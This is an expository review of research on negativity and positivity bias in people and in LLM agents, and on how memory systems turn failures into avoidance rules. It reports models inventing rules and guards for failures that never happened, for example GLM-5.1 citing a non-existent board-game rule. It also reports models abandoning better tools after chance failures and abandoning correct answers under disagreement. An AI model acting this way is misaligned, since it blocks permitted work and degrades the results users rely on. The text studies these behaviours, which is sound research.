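Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) surveyed research on emotion, relationships, learning and many other subjects in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. They concluded that bad events nearly always have the larger effect, although several good events can make up for one bad one. Their explanation, which resembles Nesse's smoke detector, is that missing a danger does more harm than missing an opportunity.

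A fair comparison needs good and bad events of equal size, and it is hard to say how many food pellets equal an electric shock. In 1973, Costantini and Hoving used marbles as both the reward and the penalty. Some children started with an empty container and won marbles for doing well, while others started with a full one and lost marbles for doing badly. The children had to walk along a board as slowly as possible, and to wait as long as possible before reporting that they had found a matching pair of animals. The children who could lose marbles held back longer. However, both tasks rewarded restraint, and the threat of a loss may be especially effective in tasks of that kind.

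In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, published the same year, Rozin and Royzman divided the bias into four parts. Negative potency means that a bad event has more effect than an equally large good one. In experiments on the endowment effect, people who had just received an object at random wanted about twice as much money to give it up as others would pay for it. Steeper negative gradients mean that dislike of a bad thing grows faster as it approaches than attraction to a good thing does. In 1948, Brown measured how hard rats pulled toward food at the end of an alley, or away from a place where they had received a shock. As the rats got closer, the pull away from the shock rose more sharply than the pull toward food did.

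Negativity dominance means that people judge a combination of good and bad things as worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, which is an example of potency. If someone who did both on the same day felt worse than neutral, that would be dominance. In unpublished data from Rozin and Royzman, people rated a sweater that both a liked and a disliked person had worn as worse than the sum of their ratings for each wearer alone.

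Greater negative differentiation means people divide bad things into more kinds than they do good things. When students listed words for emotions, 61% of the words were negative and 35% were positive.

For an agent with memory, dominance would probably be the most harmful, because one bad record could outweigh several good records of the same tool. In another survey by Rozin and Royzman, a few hundred psychology students judged how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at personal risk, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25. The survey can't separate dominance from potency, because it didn't first measure how good the students thought saving one life was.

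The two reviews disagree about how general the bias is. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions. In the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister added that other researchers had since looked for exceptions and found none. Rozin and Royzman list several. Their own data on simple gains and losses of money didn't reliably show that losses felt worse. They also think that people remember good events better than bad ones over longer periods, which Baumeister and colleagues dispute.

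Judgments of ability are another exception. Someone who acts brilliantly once and stupidly three times still seems intelligent, whereas dishonest acts outweigh honest ones. Rarity could explain both results, since brilliant and dishonest acts are unusual and so reveal more about a person. The same argument also supports learning from failure in agents that usually succeed. Rozin and Royzman doubt that rarity explains everything, because heroic acts are as rare as murders but don't cancel them out.

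### Learning more from good results

When people make the same kind of choice many times, they often give more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. In a 2017 experiment by Lefebvre and colleagues, people repeatedly chose between options that paid out with different probabilities. They changed their expectations more when a result was better than expected than when it was worse. Palminteri and Lebreton reviewed research on this positivity bias in 2022.

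Researchers describe it with an update rule that has two learning rates. Let V be the value a learner expects from an option and r the result it gets. The prediction error is δ = r − V, and the new value is

V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

An optimistic learner has a higher α⁺, and a pessimistic learner has a higher α⁻.

In the nightly export, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent values each tool at its long-run success rate, 0.84 for Ellery and 0.60 for Zanric, and Ellery then fails, δ = 0 − 0.84 = −0.84.

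With α⁻ = 0.1, Ellery's new value is 0.84 − 0.084 = 0.756

With α⁻ = 0.3, Ellery's new value is 0.84 − 0.252 = 0.588

The slower learner stays with Ellery, while the faster one switches to Zanric after a single failure. A learner with both rates at 0.3 would also switch, so the switch could reflect either a negativity bias or fast learning in general.

The difference appears over many nights. If a tool succeeds with probability p, its value settles, on average, where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

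V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

| Learner | α⁺ | α⁻ | Ellery (succeeds 84% of the time) | Zanric (succeeds 60% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

All three learners end up preferring Ellery. The bias matters more when the alternative is to do nothing. If Zanric were the only tool, and the agent left the export to a person whenever it expected less than a 50% chance of success, only the pessimistic learner would stop using Zanric. These values assume that the agent keeps using both tools. If it stops using one after bad results, its estimate for that tool can stay too low even when the learner is unbiased, which is known as the hot stove effect.

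Positivity bias also depends on whether people made the choice themselves. In a 2020 study by Chambon and colleagues, people learned more from good results than from bad ones for the option they had chosen, but more from bad results than from good ones for the option they had turned down. The bias disappeared when they watched the results of a choice that wasn't theirs. So people seem to learn most readily from evidence that they chose well. This can be consistent with negativity bias, because much of the research on negativity bias measures feelings, attention or judgments of other people rather than learning from choices.

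### Good things are alike, bad things vary

Christian Unkelbach and colleagues argue that good things resemble one another more than bad things do, an explanation that doesn't depend on how strongly anyone reacts. One reason for the resemblance is that many qualities are good only within a middle range, with a different problem on either side. For example, a room can be too hot or too cold, but comfortable rooms are all about the same temperature. Baumeister and colleagues cite a finding that fits this idea. People see bad character traits as more different from one another than good traits, with each bad trait covering a narrower range of behavior.

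An agent's successful runs may also be more alike than its failed ones. For example, successful exports may all look much the same, while failed ones may involve an expired password, a full disk or the wrong date. If so, a memory system that merges similar lessons will remove more success lessons than failure lessons.

Suppose an agent has stored 80 success lessons and 20 failure lessons. The system merges every four success lessons into one, but it reduces every four failure lessons only to three because the failures are more varied. That leaves 20 success lessons and 15 failure lessons, so failure lessons rise from 20% to 43% of the total. They would become the majority only if each were more than four times as likely to survive as a success lesson.

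Even if no part of this process gives too much weight to failure, the agent would read a list of lessons that made failure look almost as common as success, unless the system also recorded how many runs each lesson came from. However, failures aren't always varied. Nguyen and colleagues' AI tutor, for example, repeated its mistakes.

### Language models and their own choices

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, on Lefebvre and colleagues' task. In each of 50 simulated sessions, the model visited four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, each of which paid 50 cents either 25% or 75% of the time and otherwise paid nothing. Before each choice, the model read a list of its earlier results.

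The researchers fitted the two-rate rule to the model's choices and found a learning rate of 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. If a learner with those rates kept playing a machine that had a 25% chance of paying, it would come to value the machine as though it paid about 74% of the time. The model's positivity bias was much stronger than the one people showed on the same task.

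Like people, the model learned more from bad results than from good ones for a machine it hadn't chosen, and learned equally from both when the prompt stated that someone else had played. Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in these tasks. The networks developed the same pattern, so it may be a good strategy in this setting. But a fitted learning rate is only one interpretation of a series of choices. A model that merely tended to repeat its last choice could also look optimistic.

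Later work found related behavior in newer models. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models and found that they may favor their own earlier choices when evaluating options.

This could matter when a model writes lessons to memory. ReasoningBank's instructions describe the finished run as the work of "an agent", not of the model reading it. If current models resemble Claude v1.3, the model writing the lesson should give good and bad results about equal weight, while an agent in the middle of its own run would tend to play down its failures. This is a guess based on one old model, but if it is right, a test of how an agent chooses may not predict which lessons it writes.

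### Advice that contradicts the model

Language models can also give too much weight to bad news. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. They then gave Gemma advice, supposedly from another model with a known accuracy, that agreed or disagreed with its first answer. Bayes' theorem gives how much the advice should have changed Gemma's confidence.

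If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

That is a fall of 17 percentage points. When the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it, disagreement moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreement only 1.095 times as far. In this example, disagreement would lower Gemma's confidence to about 37%, and it would change its answer.

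Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing, Gemma switched its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Gemma changed its answer after 39% of disagreements when its first answer was visible, compared with 85% when it was hidden. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence even when the advice was blank. After the researchers allowed for that increase, disagreement still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement and favored visible answers.

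Disagreement is closer to a user's correction than to a failure, because the adviser may be wrong. A model might therefore react too strongly when a user objects and too weakly when a tool returns an error, even if both concern the same mistake. This would matter most for products that build memories from user corrections, and it fits the earlier finding that agents damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake.

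### Reacting to the latest result

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested models on rare wins and losses. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 100 times between a gamble and a safe option that always paid zero, and after each choice they saw what both options had paid. One gamble had a 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 0.1. Another had a 90% chance of losing 1 point and a 10% chance of winning 10, for an average gain of 0.1.

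The models mostly avoided the gamble immediately after a 10-point loss and mostly took it immediately after a 10-point win. One round later, both reactions had almost disappeared. This recency bias applied to good and bad results alike.

| Gamble | Models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Small wins, rare large loss | 74% to 90% of the time | 71% |
| Small losses, rare large win | 14% to 49% | 28% |

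The models usually took the gamble that lost points on average, so the rare large losses had too little effect on their choices overall. An agent that behaved this way would be too willing to take actions that usually go well but occasionally cause a disaster.

Other models are slow to change their choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) estimated learning rates of only 0.09 to 0.22 for models choosing between equivalent options. These models almost always picked whichever option looked slightly better, so early luck could determine their choices for a long time. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the correct rule changed partway through a task. Most models made more mistakes by sticking to the old rule than by choosing at random, while people did the reverse. A 2026 study by Haomiaomiao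 Wang, Ward and Zhang, which Nakayashiki cites, also reports rigid behavior when conditions change.

Yet a sudden change in behavior after one failure can be right. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a hidden rule switched without warning, and the accuracy of both people and models fell to nearly zero on the next trial. After that error, people were right more than 90% of the time and models about 80%. They had evidently inferred that the whole rule had changed, so they didn't need to relearn each answer separately. An agent that abandons a tool after one error may likewise have good reason to think the tool has broken.

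### Weighing a failure and writing it down

The models in these experiments showed different biases. Claude v1.3 learned too little from its own bad results, Gemma reacted too strongly to disagreement, and the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment overreacted briefly to whatever had just happened. Each experiment used different models and a different task, so a current agent could have any combination of these tendencies.

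Even a consistent bias in weighing outcomes wouldn't determine what goes into memory. Baumeister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people bet on sports, returned about a week later to talk about the games, and spent more time discussing the bets they had lost. Weiner's review of 17 studies found that people looked for causes more after failures than after successes in every study that compared the two. So someone who learns more from good results in a slot machine task might still keep a diary that mostly explains what went wrong.

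A written lesson can also affect behavior for longer than a result tracked only by the update rule. Under that rule, each new result with a tool reduces the influence of earlier ones. With both learning rates at 0.1, a failure keeps only about 35% of its original effect after ten more runs with the same tool. A written lesson stays the same until the system revises or deletes it. A model that would have recovered from a bad result by the next round, as Horowitz and Plonsky's models did, could preserve its first reaction by writing it down.

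In Nakayashiki's experiment, eleven recent models read a long log of two tools' results and learned that the better tool had just failed by chance. When their memory held an irrelevant note, they chose the worse tool for the next run only 0.4% of the time, so they weighed the failure sensibly. When it held a lesson the same model had written from that failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, although the lesson contained no new evidence about either tool. Lessons written after the worse tool succeeded by luck had almost no comparable effect.

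Nakayashiki suggests that this imbalance may come from ReasoningBank's failure instruction, which is worded as if something needs to change, although the experiment didn't test this directly. Part of the effect might also come from the model reading about the same failure twice. The experiment can't rule this out, because no version of the note only restated what had happened. But if the instruction is the main cause, an agent with no negativity bias could still write lessons that discourage it from using its best tool.

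## Whether the failures behind the rules are real

A good lesson depends on a correct diagnosis of the failure, and some failures call for no lesson. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 180 of 200 runs, while the only alternative succeeds 60% of the time. An agent picks the better tool and the tool fails, which lowers its record to 180 out of 201, or 89.6%. The tool would have to fail 100 times in a row, counting this failure, before its record fell to 60%.

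That arithmetic assumes that each failure is a separate accident, but a failure can also be the first sign that a tool has broken. Let h be the chance, before tonight's run, that the tool had broken and would keep failing. A working tool fails one time in ten, so Bayes' theorem gives the chance that it is broken after one failure:

q = h / (h + 0.1 × (1 − h))

The tool's chance of success on the next run is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is below 60% only if q is above one third. If h is 1%, q is about 9%, and the agent should stay with the tool because it will succeed about 82% of the time. After a second failure in a row, q rises to about 50%, and the agent should switch. A single failure justifies switching only if h was above about 5%.

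### Judging a decision by its result

People often judge decisions by how they turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, defined outcome bias as letting a result affect how we judge a decision when the result is irrelevant to the decision's quality.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Across all matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

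Students gave equal ratings in 46% of the matched pairs, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, comparing ratings between different people, and again found that a decision's outcome affected its rating.

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes useful evidence. Someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint that the decision was poor. Results also help people estimate the odds for a series of similar decisions, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps them learn what is in it. But if they already know the deck is ordinary, drawing a card and putting it back teaches them nothing.

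A model writing a lesson can usually read the whole run, including what the agent knew, so it seldom needs to guess from the result. The result does change the tool's estimated success rate, but after 200 earlier runs, one more failure lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

### Lessons from chance failures

Nakayashiki's experiment that linked lessons from chance failures to worse choices used 256 invented jobs like the nightly export, each with two tools. Each tool had at least 180 past runs, and the better one had succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki chose these numbers so that the better tool would stay at least ten points ahead even if its next run failed and the worse tool's next run succeeded.

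Each trial had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent checked the log and called one of the tools. The script also fixed the result, which was either a success or a temporary error, so it revealed nothing about whether the choice was sound.
2. A model read that run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instruction for successes or for failures.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one note, then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

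Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main test, in which eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool.

| Note in memory | After the better tool failed | After the better tool succeeded | After the worse tool succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The lesson from that run | 11.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| The lesson written when the same choice had the opposite result | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
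| An unexplained order to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% | 12.0% |

The main measure compares how much the result changed the model's choice with the lesson and with the irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The same calculation for the worse tool's lucky successes gives only 0.2 points. The lesson from a failure also had almost no effect when the model read it after a success, so the effect came from the lesson and the report of a failure together.

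The result for lucky successes doesn't show that success lessons are harmless. The log was a good reason to reject the worse tool, and many real agents have no log like it. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for picking the better tool but not for picking the worse one. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 jobs after reading a lesson from a lucky success, and in none after reading an irrelevant fact.

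### Differences between models and instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. One added a note to judge the decision only by the information the agent had beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one, which told the model to say so if nothing needed to change.

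The table gives the rate at which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

| Model | Irrelevant fact | ReasoningBank's instruction | With the note about judging decisions | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
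| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Three of the models never made the mistake, while Qwen 3.8 Max made it in about two out of five jobs. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen wrote worse lessons or followed them too readily.

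A lesson didn't have to name the worse tool to have this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its failure lessons and never chose it. None of Grok 4.7's failure lessons named the worse tool, yet Grok chose it after 10.5% of chance failures. In one job, Grok's better tool for building software had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs, compared with 119 of 180 for the worse one. After one chance failure, Grok wrote a general rule against relying on this record, the best evidence it had: "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". In a fresh session, Grok then began the next run with the worse tool.

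In 1,024 attempts, Kimi K3 never obeyed the unexplained order to use the worse tool, but its own lessons did lead it to use that tool. Developers who tested Kimi only by planting suspicious orders in its memory would have missed this problem.

The two changed instructions helped on average but not with every model. Mistral Large 4 did about equally badly with all three. In one job, its instruction included the note about judging decisions, but Mistral still wrote that a certain database error was a signal to switch tools immediately. As with Qwen's backup lesson, the next session applied this recovery advice to its first choice, and started with a tool that worked 59% of the time instead of one that worked 83%. Asking whether the original decision was sound doesn't prevent this, because Mistral never wrote that the decision was wrong. Nakayashiki suggests testing lessons that explicitly limit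 the switch to the run in which the error occurred.

### Chance or a lasting fault

In half the jobs, the log included a sentence explaining that failures were independent one-off events and that the next run had always started normally. The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in those jobs and 18.1 in the others. The two groups contained different jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sentence's effect.

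Most of the 11.2-point average therefore comes from jobs in which a model could have suspected a lasting fault. Choosing the worse tool is clearly a mistake only in jobs where the log ruled out such a fault. But the model had reason to doubt a lasting fault even in the other jobs, because according to the prompt, both tools were working that day and the log had been stable for months.

All the errors in the experiment were temporary, which favored the two changed instructions. If a tool had really broken, the right lesson would be to stop using it, and a model with the option of changing nothing might not write that lesson. Nobody has yet tested whether these instructions prevent false alarms but also make models miss real failures.

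### Guards against failures that never happened

The failures in Nakayashiki's work were real, even though the lessons drawn from them were poor. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would respond to failures that had not occurred. In the kind of system it studied, a model improves the software around an agent by reading records of the agent's work and proposing guards. A guard is code that repairs or blocks certain actions, and it resembles an avoidance rule that the agent can't ignore.

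The records came from a simple board game with moves such as B2 or C3, each labeled legal or illegal. The model could choose from four guards, one of which blocked "a special-rule violation". In the code, this guard only stopped illegal castling, a chess move that the game could not produce. It could therefore block a move only if the researchers inserted illegal castling by hand.

Five models each attempted every version of the task 12 times, which gives 60 runs per version.

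| Records shown to the model | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Games with a real illegal move inserted | 60 of 60 |
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games in which some squares repeated | 15 of 60 |

In one run, the model GLM-5.1 cited particular games as violations of a rule that "a cell cannot be played twice". Many board games have such a rule, but this one did not. The cited games did contain repeated squares, but the label beside every move showed that it was legal.

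GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never added the guard. Wang and colleagues found only 2 more cases in 36 runs with three additional models. The experiment shows that a model can invent a failure, but not how common this is among current models.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time and found that three had to coincide:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. When the researchers planted repeated squares, models added the guard in 13 of 60 runs. When they planted a shared column, a diagonal or a preference for corners, models never added it in 180 runs.
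- The rules had to seem open-ended. One added sentence explained that the legality labels covered every rule of the game, and the number of cases fell from 15 to 0.
- The instruction had to assume that something had gone wrong. The original described the records as "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. With a neutral request for whatever guards the records justified, the number again fell to 0.

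ReasoningBank's failure instruction is to explain why the run failed, which is likewise reasonable only if the run did fail.

The unnecessary guard did no harm, since there was no castling for it to block. A written lesson with the same mistake could do more harm, because an agent that read "never play the same square twice" would avoid legal moves, some of which might be its best.

Invented failures are also hard to measure. In an earlier version of the study, models appeared to add needless security defenses in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks. After the researchers removed those attacks and fixed another flaw in the design, models added defenses in 12 of 60 runs when the text contained words such as "password" and in 9 of 60 when it contained bland words, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

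### Systems that only add

Wang and colleagues also let the models propose guards over four rounds. The system permanently added any proposed guard that didn't lower the score, the share of games with no remaining failure. On the legal games, this score was perfect from the start. The special-rule guard was in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth.

The instruction in these runs didn't mention failing games, and each prompt showed the perfect score. Wang and colleagues think the models' role of adding guards pressured them to contribute. One model wrote that its proposal was preemptive and wouldn't affect current play.

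If a model adds the guard with probability r in each round, the chance that the system contains it after k rounds is

1 − (1 − r)^k

The measured average for r was 5%, which gives a 19% chance after four rounds, close to the 18% observed. At the same rate, the chance would pass 50% after 14 rounds. This projection is rough because most of the guards entered in the second round and few entered later.

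The score can't identify a useless guard, because removing it would leave the score unchanged. When some games contained real failures, accepting only proposals that raised the score still let the useless guard into 2 of 60 runs, because models could propose it together with guards that fixed those failures. A stricter system required the model to name a game containing a failure that the guard would remove, then checked the claim. This system never accepted the useless guard, and it accepted the needed ones in all 60 runs.

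A memory system could apply the same test before storing a failure lesson. This would keep out lessons from failures that never happened, but not the lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment, because those tools had failed. Confirming that a failure happened doesn't establish that the agent should act differently next time.

### Runs with the wrong label

Hajimiri and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the true results when ReasoningBank ran on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks.

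| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks labeled successes | 96 | 67 |
| Share of these that had failed | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Tasks labeled failures | 91 | 120 |
| Share of these that had succeeded | 40.7% | 18.4% |

More than half of the "successes" in both memories came from failed runs. Gemini's labels were barely informative. The agent had succeeded in 47% of the runs labeled successes and 41% of those labeled failures. About 53% of Gemini's labels were correct, compared with about 67% of GPT-5.4-mini's.

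When ReasoningBank labels a failed run a success, it prompts the model to explain why the approach worked, so the lesson recommends an approach that failed. When it labels a successful run a failure, the model has to explain a failure that never happened, much as in the board game. With Gemini, that would have happened on about 37 of the 187 tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues counted the mislabeled runs but not how many of the resulting lessons were wrong, and a run with the wrong final answer can still contain useful steps.

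Agent Workflow Memory had a similar problem, although it is supposed to learn only from successes. On the shopping tasks, about half of its workflow extractions followed a failed run. On tasks from a Reddit-like site, the share was 11% with Gemini and 19% with GPT-5.4-mini. The system checks new workflows for duplicates, but that check doesn't test whether they are correct.

A better judge might not solve this, because the judge sees only the agent's reasoning, its final answer and sometimes the last state of the browser, not the pages the agent visited along the way. If the agent reports a total for a customer's orders, the judge may not be able to tell whether the agent opened every page of the order history or invented the number. Showing the judge every page could require hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task.

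### A correct answer without a method

A correct label can still lead to a bad lesson if the run reached the right answer without a sound method. In an example from *Hippo* (2026), the task was to find the user's repositories with more than 100 stars on a website for software projects. The correct answer was that there were none, and the model writing the lesson had access to this answer. Its lesson was to answer "not applicable" if no repository passed the threshold, with no explanation of how to check.

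The agent then read this lesson, drawn from an apparent success, when attempting three related tasks for which suitable repositories did exist. The lesson led it to answer "not applicable" every time, so it failed all eight attempts at each task.

A later version of the system hid the correct answer from the model writing the lesson and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to open the agent's list of projects, sort them by stars and check the counts, and with it the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. The developers made both changes at once, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

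### Checking a lesson against its source

Even when a failure is real and the label is correct, the model can misread the cause. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory contained a false rule that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, so it should throw them instead. The agent was among the weakest tower builders in its group, even though it knew a useful technique for obtaining blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of the rule, its tallest towers became significantly taller.

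The researchers could erase the rule because they knew it was false. An agent has to discover this for itself, which is difficult if its memory contains only the lesson. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, the system behind their earlier crafting example, so that the agent could check a lesson against the run it came from. WikiTrace stores each lesson with links to a summary of that run and to the full record of the agent's actions and observations. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

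Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times without memory. A model acting as judge linked 52% of the failures to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 cases the memory was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. Reading the original run could expose either problem.

WikiTrace produced the best average score across eight sets of tasks:

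| | No memory | Lessons alone | Lessons with links to their sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Normally solved tasks that the agent failed | 9.7% when run again | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 13 of the examined failures with WikiTrace, compared with 26 when the agent had the lessons alone. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task.

The agent opened a summary or full record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. What it read changed its plan in 43% of those runs. WikiTrace's advantage over lessons alone was 10.4 points when the agent looked up a source after running into a problem or doubting a lesson, and 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. But the agent chose when to look, so these figures don't measure the effect of looking.

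Some of the benefit may have come from the instructions rather than the records. The agent with lessons alone had neither links to the sources nor an instruction to check lessons against them. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a source, it did better than the agent with lessons alone and reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Being told when to doubt a lesson may have made it more selective.

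The benchmarks also gave WikiTrace the true result of every run, an advantage many deployed systems lack. If a judge had wrongly labeled a run, the agent would have had to notice the error from the record. This might be possible when the record shows a procedure working, as it did in the crafting task.

Chance failures are harder to catch this way. If an agent opened the record behind "use Zanric when Ellery fails", it would find that Ellery had failed. It would have to compare that night with many others to recognize bad luck, but Nakayashiki's models chose the worse tool even though they already had that comparison.

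## Whether wrong avoidance rules get corrected and right ones survive

A wrong rule does little damage if the agent soon finds out that it is wrong. The hot stove effect makes that unlikely for avoidance rules, because an agent that follows one stops collecting evidence about what it avoids.

Suppose an agent uses a tool that works 90% of the time and gives it up for good after one failure. The chance of 22 successes in a row is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so the agent has about a 90% chance of giving up the tool by run 22. On average, it does so on run 10. An agent that follows this rule will eventually abandon every tool that isn't perfect, and each decision will be based on a real failure in its records.

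The opposite mistake, overrating a bad tool, corrects itself because the agent keeps using the tool and soon sees it fail. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that jumps on a hot stove will never do so again, but will never jump on a cold one either.

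### How a fair learner becomes pessimistic

The agent above overreacts to a single failure, but the effect can occur without overreaction. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a learner with no dislike of risk can come to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff, even if it follows the best possible learning policy.

A simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. A learner chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Its estimate of the risky option's payoff is x. This estimate changes only when the learner picks the risky option and receives a payoff r. It then becomes (1 − b)x + br, where b is the weight on the newest payoff. The learner picks the risky option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), so a larger k makes its choices follow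 its estimate more strictly.

The long-run share of risky choices follows in three steps:

1. Over many tries, the beliefs that the learner holds just after a try spread around m with variance bv/(2 − b).
2. At belief x, the next try comes after 1 + e^(−kx) rounds on average, counting the round of the try itself.
3. Averaging that wait over the spread of beliefs gives 1 + exp(−km + k²bv/(2(2 − b))). The learner makes one risky choice per wait, so the share is

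1 / (1 + exp(−km + k²bv/(2(2 − b))))

With m = 0, v = 1, k = 2 and b = 0.5, the learner takes the risky option 34% of the time, although the two options are equally good and an unbiased chooser would take each half the time. This happens because the learner corrects overestimates faster than underestimates. When a lucky streak has raised its belief to 1, it tries the risky option again within 1.1 rounds on average and soon corrects the belief, but when an unlucky streak has lowered its belief to −1, the average wait is 8.4 rounds. The learner would choose the risky option half the time only if that option yielded a third of a point more than the safe one on average.

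Denrell and March found that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably recalled, but that such a learner is also more likely to persist with options that really are poor. The formula gives the same trade-off:

| Learner | Share of risky choices if the options are equally good | Share if the risky option is worse by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, k = 2 | 34% | 6% |
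| Slower learning (b = 0.1) | 47% | 11% |
| Less precise choices (k = 1) | 46% | 24% |
| Only the latest result counts (b = 1) | 12% | 2% |

A softer rule, such as "prefer other tools", would reduce the problem without removing it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) examines learners that sample an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. In one example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is 1/6 if the first two samples average +1, because the later samples dilute them more, but −2/3 if the first two average −1. Overall, the final average is below the true mean of zero 58.7% of the time.

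Careful reasoning doesn't fully solve this. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners, who allow for how few samples they have, are right on average in such a setting, but that most still end up too pessimistic. A minority with beliefs that are far too high offsets them in the average. The bias in simple averages disappears as samples accumulate, but a complete ban prevents further samples.

Denrell's 2007 paper adds an exception. If an option usually goes slightly well and occasionally goes very badly, learners can learn to take too much risk, because many of them haven't experienced the bad result yet. So the hot stove effect won't reliably make an agent careful about rare disasters. It mostly discourages options that disappoint often enough for the agent to notice.

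Researchers disagree about how strongly the hot stove effect shapes people's choices. Fujikawa had 42 students choose 400 times between a button that always gave 3 points and one that gave 4 points 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.2. They chose the better, riskier button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier research. Three students pressed it only once. Two never pressed it, so a bad experience with it can't explain why they avoided it. People also tend to rely on small samples, which often contain no zeros. Fujikawa thinks this pushed students toward the riskier button and hid part of the hot stove effect.

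### Learning which beans to eat

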